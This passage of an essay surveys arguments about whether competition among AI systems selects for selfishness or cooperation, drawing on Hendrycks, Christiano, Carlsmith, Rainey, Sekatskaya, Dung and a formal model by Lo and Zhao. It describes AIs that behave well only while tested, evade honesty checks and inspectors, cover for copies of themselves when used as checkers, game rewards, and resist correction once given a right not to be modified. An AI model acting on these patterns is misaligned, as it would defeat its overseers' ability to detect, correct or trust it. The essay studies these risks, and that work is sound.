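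This reasoning leaves out how other people respond. A customer might pay extra for an agent that never cheats, and a supplier might refuse to deal with any other kind. Scruples would then be an advantage, provided that others could tell a scrupulous agent from one that cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted its cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that thousands of generations of punishment have not removed predatory people from human societies, because such people mostly behave well when they might be caught. An AI that could recognise a test would pass in the same way, by behaving well while it was being tested.

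The fourth step depends on speed. Hendrycks suggests that AIs might eventually revise their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, in which case the 94 rounds in the earlier example would take less than an hour. But a revision is a round of selection only if something sorts the good revisions from the bad ones. It may take months to learn which of two agents makes more money in a market, and years for a court to punish the one that cheated. Selection would keep pace with the revisions only if machines also did most of the judging. That could happen, particularly if AIs were designing, testing and buying other AIs.

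As for the fifth step, animals and people often help relatives, or partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks points out that AIs would have far more in common with one another than with us, and that very capable AIs would gain little from our help. He therefore expects AIs to favour one another, and compares our position to that of ravens, which people seldom bother to cooperate with.

### How much "selfish" covers

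Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI that is generous to other AIs but not to people counts as selfish. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job often counts too, even if it has no concept of a worker. By that standard, the spreadsheet programs that replaced clerks would count as somewhat selfish. Selection plausibly favours selfish AI in this sense, since much of this selfishness is ordinary automation. The catastrophe comes from the second and fourth steps, in which people give up control and can't get it back.

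Hendrycks's most extreme prediction is "fitness convergence". If AIs can edit their own values, some may start to value spreading for its own sake, and they will outcompete AIs that care about anything else. This is close to Berglas's view. Hendrycks doesn't think this would be good for the AIs either. Arms races among them would waste resources, and if AIs can suffer, they could suffer in a world of permanent conflict. His argument therefore implies that this outcome would be bad for social welfare even if the welfare of AIs is included.

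Boudry and Friederich point out that people still do the selecting, but Hendrycks thinks it hardly matters who chooses if competition dictates the choice. A manager chooses the more ruthless agent to keep the company alive, but in a competitive market a manager who decided otherwise would lose the job. This argument is persuasive only when competition is fierce. A company with a comfortable lead can act on its scruples and survive, and a law that binds all its rivals can make this possible for every company. Hendrycks accepts that selection can be stronger or weaker, depending on how fast AIs adapt, how varied they are and how intensely their owners compete.

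### What Hendrycks would do about it

He proposes remedies at three levels and finds weaknesses in all of them. The first is to give AIs better objectives, since people often reward something close to what they want and get that instead. He tells the story of a dog in Paris that was given a steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine in 1908, and was later found to be pushing children in so that it could rescue them for more steaks. A boat-racing AI similarly learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

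Hendrycks suggests using a simulated "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to one flawed objective. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, perhaps 40% for utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, and 30% each for Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with digital minds that produce more happiness from the same energy. The Kantians would forbid killing anyone but might not care whether people flourish. The two groups could agree to leave humans alive and make them happy, which would be better for humans than rule by either group. But a parliament inside one AI would not constrain a competitor's AI that lacks one.

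The second level is inside the system, where researchers could build an AI that reports only what it believes, add an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions, or use other AIs to inspect its workings for hidden plans. Hendrycks worries that selection would favour AIs that evade these checks. An AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe, for example, would pass an honesty test. As evidence that people deceive themselves in the same way, he cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

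The third level is institutions, which matter because well-behaved individuals can still produce a result that none of them wants, as fishers do when they empty a sea. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, and to agree on limits as they have for nuclear and chemical weapons. He also suggests an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs and people that would band together against any AI trying to seize power. It is similar to Bostrom's singleton, but looser. It fails if one AI becomes stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if its members turned on people. To prevent that, he would make the AIs depend on humans to spread, but he expects selection to gradually remove this dependence because AIs could do more without it.

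He also advises against building AIs that can suffer or giving AIs rights in the next few decades, since both would make it harder to remove dangerous systems. He doesn't think any of these measures is enough alone, but he hopes that several imperfect ones will make up for one another's weaknesses, and that companies and countries will agree to compete less.

### The reply that patience wins

Neither Bostrom nor Hendrycks says much about agents that anticipate competition and plan for it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that selection does not particularly favour self-interest. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. To keep the second from taking everything, the first will gather resources too, or organise others to stop its rival, and make people happy later. The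 paperclip-maker in the last section could preserve its goal in the same way.

An altruist can accumulate wealth as fast as a purely acquisitive agent if it waits to spend on others. Suppose that wealth grows by 5% a year when its owner reinvests all of it. A purely acquisitive agent that starts with $1 has about $131 after a century. An altruist that starts with the same amount but spends enough each year to reduce growth to 3% has only about $19. An altruist that reinvests everything also has about $131, and can then spend it on other people.

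If this is right, selection favours caring about the distant future, whatever one wants to happen in it. Christiano expects most selfish preferences to fade, because few people have selfish wishes about what happens a thousand years from now. He thinks people's hopes for the very long run are mostly moral, so he expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He admits that he formed this impression mainly from academics and intellectuals.

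He also has to explain why evolution has produced so many selfish animals. He argues that animals don't plan centuries ahead. A rabbit can't work out that it should multiply now so that its descendants can do good later, so evolution had to give it immediate drives to eat and breed. People plan further ahead, but they can't pass on their values unchanged. Children differ from their parents, and a charity slowly takes on the outlook of the people it hires. Machines, however, could plan over very long periods and build successors with exactly the values they chose.

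This reply is strongest for space travel. A probe that builds copies of itself at each new star would already have to carry engines, factories and a vast store of data. Instructions to create happy lives once the expansion was over would add almost nothing to the load. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, and accidents along the way would matter far more. The race is also finite, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a tiny handicap that would be fatal in an endless race hardly matters.

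The reply shows how good values could survive competition, but even if patient altruists won completely, a long period with very little welfare might come first. While the competition lasted, they would have to work as hard as everyone else and use the most efficient workers, conscious or not. Bostrom's joyless economy could therefore last for a very long time even if the agents running it sincerely intended to end it.

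### What the reply takes for granted

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, uses Christiano's later name for the central idea, the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for agents with bad ones, so they have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will almost certainly lose as workers, but that this needn't mean their values lose too. People might direct highly competitive AIs, much as a parent who isn't good at fighting can hire a guard. He then finds quite a few places where the assumption breaks down.

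A patient agent needs secure property so that it can keep what it saves. If attackers have the advantage, it must spend its savings on weapons for as long as anyone threatens it, and it could lose everything through one mistake. Carlsmith reports that acquaintances often tell him with great confidence that defence would be easier than attack in space, but he is less certain.

The problem is worst with what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume. An altruist and a paperclip-maker racing to colonise space could agree not to burn whole galaxies as fuel, since both want something left at the end. Locusts have no reason to agree. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and an altruist who did the same would have no resources left to help anyone. Carlsmith uses this example to distinguish two problems that people often confuse. Competition can leave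 all the competitors worse off, in which case they can in principle make a deal. Good values can also be a handicap in themselves, and then there may be no deal to make.

Caring about others can also put an agent at a disadvantage that it can't avoid by waiting. Someone who refuses to lie or to make workers suffer, or who wants to keep fragile human bodies alive, has to act on those values during the competition. An altruist who cares only about the final total can put off almost everything, but most people's morality also covers what happens along the way. The law-abiding agent in Hendrycks's example has the same problem, because it can't put off obeying the law.

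The reply also depends on values surviving copying. Bostrom and Christiano both expect machines to copy data almost perfectly, and Assadi adds that an AI needn't age and that its owners could restore an earlier version if its goals drifted. But perfect copying helps only if the values were right to begin with and learning doesn't change them afterwards. A reader commenting on Christiano's post doubted that people could build such stable agents in time, or that the agents would be efficient enough to survive against rivals built with less care. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and said he hadn't addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle it at more than 50% but less than 90%.

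Patient people aren't necessarily kind, either. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that fanatics also care about the distant future, and models the competition with a continuous-time version of the selection equation. In one run, altruists who plan for the long term start as 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics start as 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists rise to just over 20%, then decline as the fanatics take over. Crawford chose these numbers for illustration and admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to keep such an advantage forever. The result still shows that patient altruists have to outcompete other patient agents as well as short-sighted ones.

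Crawford also doubts that far-sighted agents would always beat short-sighted ones. People who care a lot about the future and know how little they understand it tend to avoid drastic, irreversible steps. A politician who thinks only about the next election may take such steps without hesitation and unintentionally shape the next century.

### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about values or definitions. No experiment can show whether a shrinking share of a growing world is a disaster, or whether an AI that puts someone out of work should be called selfish. But most of the premises are claims about how the world works or will work that could turn out to be false.

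| Premise | Needed for | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems compete hard, with nobody in overall control | Both pessimistic arguments | One power gains a lasting lead, or enforceable agreements limit the competition |
| Consciousness and enjoyment reduce productivity | Bostrom's argument | The most capable minds turn out to be conscious anyway, or contented minds work better |
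| Weaker scruples bring more success | Hendrycks's argument | Cheats usually get caught and pay more than they gained, or buyers can recognise honest agents and prefer them |
| Selection outruns human correction | Hendrycks's argument | People review each new version, or results in the real world arrive too slowly for rapid selection |
| Advanced AIs gain nothing from people | Hendrycks's argument | AIs continue to need human permission, money or labour in order to spread |
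| Agents can keep what they save | Christiano's reply | Attack is cheaper than defence |
| Values survive copying and learning | Christiano's reply | Goals drift as systems learn, or training instils the wrong goals at the start |
| Good values can wait | Christiano's reply | Winning requires acts that good agents would refuse to commit |

Researchers can already study some of these questions, such as whether AI agents that cheat do better and whether training gives them the goals their developers intended. Others, such as the balance between attack and defence in space, will stay guesswork for a long time.

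Accurate copying of values could help either kind or ruthless AI systems, depending on when it becomes possible. Once systems can pass on their values without error, selection can act only on the differences that already exist between lineages. Faithful copying makes it easier for kind systems to stay kind if they hold most of the resources by then, but it also preserves ruthlessness if ruthless systems have already spread. Christiano's reply is therefore strongest for the very long run and weakest for the period Hendrycks is worried about, when people first hand power to machines.

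## The argument that selection favours cooperation and moral concern

Christiano's patient altruists survive competition by putting off their kindness. Biologists have found several ways for animals to gain by helping others straight away, which gives some reason to expect cooperation from AI systems that evolve by competing. But helpers give something up to benefit others, so freeloaders do better than the helpers around them. Helping can spread only if enough of the benefit goes to other helpers.

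AI systems could meet that condition and cooperate closely with one another while still treating humans as badly as Hendrycks fears, so for each mechanism we need to ask whom it would lead them to help.

### Helping copies of oneself

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a tendency to help relatives will spread. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* extra offspring. The tendency spreads when

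*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, half-siblings 1/4 and first cousins 1/8. If helping costs 1 and gives 3, selection favours helping a full sibling, because 1/2 × 3 is 1.5. It doesn't favour helping a half-sibling, because 1/4 × 3 is only 0.75.

Relatedness here means how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's variant. Two strangers share almost all their DNA, but their relatedness is about zero because everyone else has those genes too.

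If several lineages of AI models compete and the copies within each lineage are identical, relatedness (*r*) within a lineage is 1, the highest possible value. Selection then favours helping another copy whenever that copy gains more than the helper loses. A copy might give its computing time to another or even shut itself down. The cells of an animal's body, which all descend from one fertilised egg, make similar sacrifices.

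But Hamilton's rule predicts which behaviour will become common after many rounds of selection, so it doesn't imply that two copies fresh from training will be loyal to each other. If a buyer and a seller each hire a copy of the same model to negotiate, the copies have identical weights but opposite instructions. Customers would soon stop using a model that let the other copy win. As long as people choose which systems to run and can notice this favouritism, they can select against it.

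Kin selection among AI copies doesn't extend to people. A person doesn't carry the model's weights, so helping a person creates no extra copies unless somebody rewards the help by making some. Kinship among AIs could even harm people. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, for example, the checker might cover for the other copy. Lo and Zhao derive a rule resembling Hamilton's that can include people, but it does so because the machines in their model depend on people.

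### Helping those who can help back

Animals and people also help unrelated partners they expect to meet again. Suppose two partners can each give up 1 point per round to give the other 3, and each keeps helping until the other refuses, then never helps again. If both help, each gains 2 points per round, while one who refuses gains 3 points in that round and nothing afterwards.

If *w* is the chance that each round leads to another, the average number of rounds is 1 ÷ (1 − *w*). Cooperating is therefore worth 2 ÷ (1 − *w*) on average, while cheating is worth 3, so cooperating is better when *w* is above one third. For example, cooperating is worth 4 when *w* is one half, but only about 2.7 when *w* is one quarter. In general, cooperating is better when *w* is greater than cost ÷ benefit.

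This condition allows cooperation to last but doesn't guarantee that it will start. Refusing to help is also stable when both partners do it, since neither gains by being the only one to help.

Reputation extends the same logic to strangers. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's simple 1998 model, people help those known to have helped others. Helping brings a net gain if the chance of knowing a stranger's record exceeds cost ÷ benefit, so the threshold in this example is again one third.

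Whether an AI gains by cooperating with people depends on what they can give it, what it gives up for them, and how likely they are to deal with each other again. If the AI gives up 1 unit for help worth 3, a one-third chance of future dealings is enough to favour cooperation. If the help is worth only 1.1, the chance has to be at least 91%. If it is worth less than 1, even certainty isn't enough. The prospect of future dealings therefore won't protect people who have nothing to offer and no way to punish mistreatment.

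Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI treat people well. The AI might profit from doing so, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none is likely to be enough unless people deliberately design for it. *Benevolence* (2012), a short encyclopedia entry that Fox edited, says the first is unreliable because rewards and punishments from humans matter to an AI only while the two sides have roughly equal power.

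Reciprocity doesn't require equal power. A supermarket is far more powerful than any of its customers, but it still has a reason to serve them because they pay it. People would be safe from this particular danger as long as they controlled something that an AI needed and that was harder to seize or replace than to trade for.

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya proposes a contract that would give advanced AIs a legal right not to be deleted and ownership of their weights and the computers they run on. In return, the AIs would pay taxes, obey the law and add to human wealth. She thinks they would have a reason to keep the contract because they would depend on people for electricity, chips and functioning institutions, and a war would put all of these at risk.

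Sekatskaya accepts that robots might eventually do all the physical work. The contract would then rest mainly on the risks of war, so it would weaken as people became less able to fight back. She also leaves a problem about copies for later debate. If every copy had a right to exist and to own its hardware, the lineages that copied themselves most would gain the most rights, and the law would protect Bostrom's overcrowded economy.

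Sekatskaya also expects AIs to police one another, since a system that tried to seize power would threaten the others. This is plausible if the system attacked everyone. Other AIs would have less reason to intervene if it took only from people, unless they cared about people or thought they themselves might be next. Researchers have measured how well AI agents cooperate with one another, but a good reputation among AIs need not depend on how an AI treats humans.

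Fox used our treatment of horses to show how little reciprocity protects the weak. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the writer Lincoln Cannon replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a broader view. People who care about horses can punish cruelty to them, even though the horses can't. The example offers some hope, but people who had lost their bargaining power would need powerful friends, and reciprocity doesn't explain why those friends would care.

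### Competition between groups

Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members helped one another would defeat tribes whose members didn't. Helpers could then spread even if each of them did worse than the freeloaders in the same tribe.

Imagine two groups of 100, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Everyone starts with 2 offspring. Each helper gives up 1 of these to produce 3 more for the group, which all its members share equally. The results are:

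| | Group with 80 helpers | Group with 20 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per helper | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Offspring per freeloader | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Total offspring | 360 | 240 |
| Helpers' share afterwards | 75.6% | 13.3% |

Helpers' share falls within both groups, but it rises from 50% to 50.7% of the whole population because the more helpful group grows faster. The average helper lives in a group where 68% are helpers, and the average freeloader in one where 32% are. The difference of 0.36 serves as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, and multiplying it by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, barely more than the cost of 1. If the groups were more alike, helpers would decline. They would also decline eventually if the groups never split or mixed, because freeloaders would take over each one.

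In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey describes an experiment in which two of his colleagues filled 60 small wells with a mixture of two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. The green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 of the wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used them to start 60 new wells. When they chose wells at random, the green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, which looked yellow, both strains survived.

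The red bacteria survived in those wells because the researchers wanted yellow, and people may keep their jobs in companies that use AI for a somewhat similar reason. If mixed teams of people and AIs outperform teams made up only of AIs, competition between companies will tend to keep people in work, even if AIs are better at most individual tasks. If people slow the team down, the same competition will push them out.

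The procedure also did little good for individual red bacteria, because the researchers discarded half of the communities in every round, including the red cells in them. Selection between groups can preserve a type without protecting its members, and the cooperation it favours is often against other groups. For example, an army of humans and AIs could work together perfectly and still harm its enemies.

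### Preferences that are partly moral

The models above concern behaviour. In 2013, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which preferences would survive if people acted on them and those who did well left more offspring. They found a place for someone who cares partly about his own payoff and partly about doing what would work well if everyone did it. Such a person tries to maximise

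(1 − *k*) × own payoff + *k* × own payoff if the partner acted the same way

A person is purely selfish when *k* is 0, and when *k* is 1 he follows something like Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only as he could want everyone to act. Suppose again that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If both partners help, each is 2 better off. He will therefore help if 2*k* is greater than 1 − *k*, that is, if *k* is above one third.

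Alger and Weibull proved that selection favours a *k* equal to the probability that a rare type meets its own kind minus the probability that other people meet that type. If partners meet at random, *k* is 0 and selection favours selfishness. If a rare type meets its own kind half the time, as it would among siblings who inherit their preferences from one parent or the other, *k* is one half. A population with this *k* is hard to invade because its members already behave in the way that would be best for a newcomer who sometimes meets its own kind.

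The proof assumes that partners can't see each other's preferences, so moral people survive in the model without having to show that they are moral. This makes the result more impressive. For AIs that mostly deal with copies of themselves, the model predicts a *k* close to 1, which would make them almost perfect Kantians.

However, the payoffs in the formula are the agent's own. A Kantian AI would judge an action by how well it would do itself if every AI acted the same way. It would therefore reject cheating another AI, but it might accept taking farmland from people to build data centres, because the formula leaves out the people's losses. Selection could therefore produce an AI society with strict moral rules and no concern for outsiders. Many human societies have come close to this, severely punishing those who killed a neighbour and honouring those who killed a foreigner.

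### When separate creatures become one

Occasionally, cooperating partners merge into a single whole, which biologists call a major evolutionary transition in individuality. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed many-celled animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies that reproduce through a queen. Selection then acts mainly on the whole, and the parts can no longer reproduce independently. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* mentions several arrangements that keep the parts cooperating, including policing, a division between parts that reproduce and parts that don't, and starting each new whole from very few cells.

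Some of these mergers involve relatives, as when cells that descend from one ancestor stay together. Others involve unrelated organisms. The complex cells of animals and plants, for example, began when two different microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies its energy.

In September 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI might merge in a similar way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes their proposed division of labour, in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg point to early signs such as people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get. They present the idea as speculative.

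For natural selection to act on a human and an AI together, the pair has to produce similar pairs. Rainey had already suggested a simple way to arrange this. A law could require everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. Families whose devices helped them to have more children would then leave more pairs of the same kind. Rainey thinks such a transition could begin soon, and people would quickly depend on their devices.

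The speed seems doubtful because AI companies replace their models many times in one human generation. A teenager who swapped an inherited assistant for the latest one would break the chain of inheritance, and a company that updated everyone's assistant at once would remove most of the differences between families. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups could alter what parents pass on.

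A faster route is through business. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that companies compete but don't usually have offspring. If an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the owners could copy it to a new site, hire new people and get a similar company. Markets would then select among these combinations of people and AI. Rainey expects that companies would choose, train and keep workers according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

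Hochberg says that such a change need not be threatening, because earlier transitions took away the parts' autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". Stability is a poor measure of whether the change would be good for the humans involved, though. The ancestors of mitochondria gained greatly in fitness by joining a larger cell, and their descendants now live in almost every animal and plant, but they also lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. We don't mind this because a mitochondrion, unlike a human, has no life that can go well or badly from its own point of view.

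Rainey is more pessimistic than Hochberg on this point. He warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. He also considers a human society organised like a beehive, with one breeding line and everyone else sterile, and calls it "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people now alive.

A whole that needs its parts benefits from looking after them. A body feeds its cells, and a company may keep its workers healthy. But the whole only needs to keep its parts as healthy and contented as its own success requires, and bodies also kill billions of their own cells every day when this benefits the body. A thriving company or human–AI combination also might not have any experiences that could make up for its members' losses. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separates the question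 of whether such a combination would have a mind of its own from the question of whether selection acts on it.

A merger isn't inevitable, either. Rainey compares AI with cancers that spread between animals, such as those found in dogs and Tasmanian devils. These tumours began as an animal's own cells and then evolved for many generations as parasites. AI could likewise begin as part of our lineage and end up working against us. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process so that they keep their agency. The ability to leave would be a large part of that agency, because a worker who can quit has bargaining power, unlike a mitochondrion, which can't leave its cell.

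### Would evolution lead AI to human morality?

Kinship, reciprocity and group competition protect those who resemble the helper or have something to offer. Some philosophers hope that an AI would develop broader concern by evolving or reasoning its way to moral values like ours.

Sekatskaya bases one version of this hope on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, although their ancestors looked very different, because both have to move quickly through water. She argues that intelligent social beings may also arrive at similar moral rules, because any society needs them to function. AI starts closer to such rules because it learns from human writing and developers train it to behave well. Sekatskaya says these values could last, provided that cooperation "remains mutually beneficial".

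That condition brings back the problem of reciprocity. For example, she suggests that any social species is likely to forbid killing members of one's own group, but this rule doesn't specify who belongs to the group.

Sekatskaya takes more seriously the objection that an AI able to rewrite itself could delete its moral sense once this became convenient. She answers with an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it, even if someone offered us a reward and promised no consequences, because we care about babies now. An AI that truly cared about people would likewise refuse to delete its moral sense.

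This is a good answer, and it follows from Bostrom's point that agents tend to protect their goals. But it works only for an AI that already cares, because an AI that didn't care would protect its indifference just as firmly. Sekatskaya also thinks an AI will hold its values sincerely only if people stop modifying it without its consent. If its values were slightly wrong, people would then have no means to correct them unless the AI agreed.

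### Would reasoning lead AI to morality?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doesn't rely on evolution. He begins with Bostrom's machine, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and asks what would count as a paperclip. It's unclear whether staples would count, or clips too small to hold any paper, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has already turned all the paper and all the people into clips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its own goal in more detail.

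It is hard to see what would guide a machine in correcting its own goal. If it used some deeper standard, that standard would have been its real goal all along, and without a standard the change would be arbitrary. Petersen's answer is that the machine would seek coherence, looking for the version of its goal that fitted best with everything else it wanted and believed.

Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows the case of Hortense, an imaginary woman who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will care and try to cancel. To make sure the operation happens, she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, so she is more like two people in conflict than one person with odd tastes.

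Software has no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a successor, so a coherent machine would have to treat all of them as partners in one continuing project. Petersen extends this project into the past to include the machine's designers, whose purposes grew out of other people's purposes. The machine would consult all of these purposes to decide what its own goal meant. Petersen says that reconciling everyone's goals in this way is more or less what ethics is.

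The step into the past is the weakest, because an agent has a practical reason to make its successors share its goals but no such reason to adopt the goals of its makers. A woman who knows why her parents wanted her to be a doctor can become a musician without being incoherent. Recent developments in AI also make Petersen's starting point less important. Today's language models have read so much human writing that they can easily guess what someone who asks for more paperclips has in mind, though this doesn't show whether they want what that person wants.

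Petersen grants that someone could coherently want to maximise suffering, so coherence alone isn't enough to make an agent ethical. He also admits that a machine with a simple, exact goal, such as making clips of one particular alloy and size, might never need to consult anyone. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

Fox thought complex goals were dangerous too. As Cannon recounts his argument, humans can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals would rule out our survival. His argument has the same weakness as the arguments about randomly chosen goals, but it shows that complexity by itself won't make a goal humane.

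### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) challenges the more general assumption that a superintelligence would be moral in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He is willing to grant that moral reasoning develops together with other kinds of reasoning, so that a system brilliant at everything else would be brilliant at ethics too. But he argues that such a system might still not care about acting on its moral conclusions. If it wanted only paperclips, it could see that it ought to change its goal and still have no motive to do so.

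People sometimes rethink their deepest goals, which seems to count against Dung. He replies that people don't revise basic drives such as hunger, and that an AI's final goal might be like one of those. The comparison is imperfect, because hunger strikers override that drive for a moral cause. Dung's better reply is that humans may be built differently from AIs in this respect.

The most ambitious argument for a moral superintelligence comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. It assumes that there are objective moral truths and that a superintelligence could discover them. It also assumes moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. If these assumptions hold, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or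 leaned toward the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism.

Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists know that a person can lecture expertly on ethics and be unmoved by it, but they say that such a person doesn't really make moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, but describing the machine this way would not make it less dangerous.

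Dung also offers some evidence from AI research. Developers can train a system to become extremely good at raising almost any score they choose, such as the points in a video game, and becoming good at this doesn't lead the system to pursue something else. But he leaves open whether the same holds for the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. Perhaps a system can learn to handle the full range of real-world problems only if it is trained toward certain kinds of goal. If so, greater ability would restrict a system's goals somewhat, though not necessarily to moral ones.

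Even a superintelligence with excellent morals might not side with humans. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues that a mind that could see every point of view would have no more reason to favour our species than one race. He doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to carry on as they are. It might, for example, close every slaughterhouse against the wishes of most people. Anyone who includes animals in social welfare could count that as a great improvement, but people who hope that AI will discover morality often assume that its moral views will match their own.

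## Mathematical models of humans and AIs evolving together

Reciprocity gives an AI a reason to treat people well only while they have something to offer it. Lo and Zhao turn this idea into a mathematical model in which humans and AIs both reproduce, and each population affects the other's growth. The model shows when selection among AI systems would favour helping people, and whether the help would last and be enough for humans to survive.

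### Who reproduces, and what helping costs

The individual in the model is an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances in the same lineage inherit the same policy. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

In each cycle, an instance either takes the self-directed action, putting everything it earns into making more instances, or takes the aligned action, spending a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. A lineage passes on its aligned share, *f*, the probability that an instance takes the aligned action. "Aligned" describes only behaviour here, and the model does not include the systems' motives.

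Each cycle also has a probability *p* of a shared failure. Instances of one lineage have the same weights and often use the same data centres, so a flaw or a power cut could stop them all at once. An instance then leaves copies only if people restore it or the lineage has its own means of recovery. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, they never make a mistake, and if it is 1/2, they are equally likely to restore either kind. In normal cycles, they can hand out rewards, such as data or hardware, with the same accuracy.

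### Why the highest average can lose

Shared failures matter because growth multiplies from one round to the next. Suppose good and bad rounds are equally common. One type leaves 3 copies per individual in a good round and 0.1 in a bad one, while another leaves 1.2 in both. The first type has the higher average, 1.55, but one good round and one bad one together multiply its numbers by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it dwindles to almost nothing over many rounds. The same two rounds multiply the second type's numbers by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

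In the long run, the type with the highest average logarithm of growth wins, and this average is the measure Lo and Zhao use. This measure differs from the ordinary average only because a bad round hits everyone at once. If each individual had its own luck, half of the first type would do well in every round, and the type would grow by 1.55.

A lineage can therefore gain by dividing its instances between the two actions. Self-directed instances make more copies in normal cycles, but people are more likely to restore the aligned ones after a failure.

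### How much helping selection favours

Theorem 1 gives the aligned share that grows fastest. It uses *r* = 2*s* − 1, which runs from 0 when people restore instances at random to 1 when they always choose correctly. *B* is the reward in a normal cycle, as a fraction of an instance's normal output, and *a* is the AI's own capacity to restore instances divided by the human capacity. Provided that people can restore at least some instances:

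- If *s* = 1/2, then *f* = 0.
- If *s* > 1/2 and *rB* ≥ *c*, then *f* = 1.
- If *s* > 1/2 and *rB* < *c*, then

*f* = *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) ÷ (*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) ÷ *r* − (1 − *p*)*a* ÷ *r*

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

If people can't tell helpful instances from unhelpful ones, helping is purely a loss and disappears. If the extra reward for helping at least matches what an instance loses by helping, every instance helps. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. In all other cases, the lineage helps only as much as the insurance is worth. The long formula starts with the value of that insurance, then subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get through human mistakes and the protection the lineage can provide for itself.

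Benefits shared equally by all lineages therefore give none of them a selective advantage. Suppose helpful AIs make people richer, and people spend the money on more computers for every lineage. Lineages that never helped gain just as much as those that did, without giving anything up to help. Selection would favour kindness in Butler's machines only if people could tell which machines had been kind.

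Suppose the chance of a shared failure is 0.02 per cycle, helping uses up 0.05 of output, and people are right 90% of the time and give no rewards. Then *r* is 0.8. The insurance is worth 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, and human mistakes subtract 0.98 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.1225. What remains depends on how well the AI can restore itself.

| AI's restoration capacity, as a fraction of humans' | Aligned share that selection favours |
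|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.23 or more | 0 |

Helping thus disappears long before AI can restore itself as well as people can restore it. It also disappears if people's accuracy falls below about 78%, even if the AI has no other way to recover.

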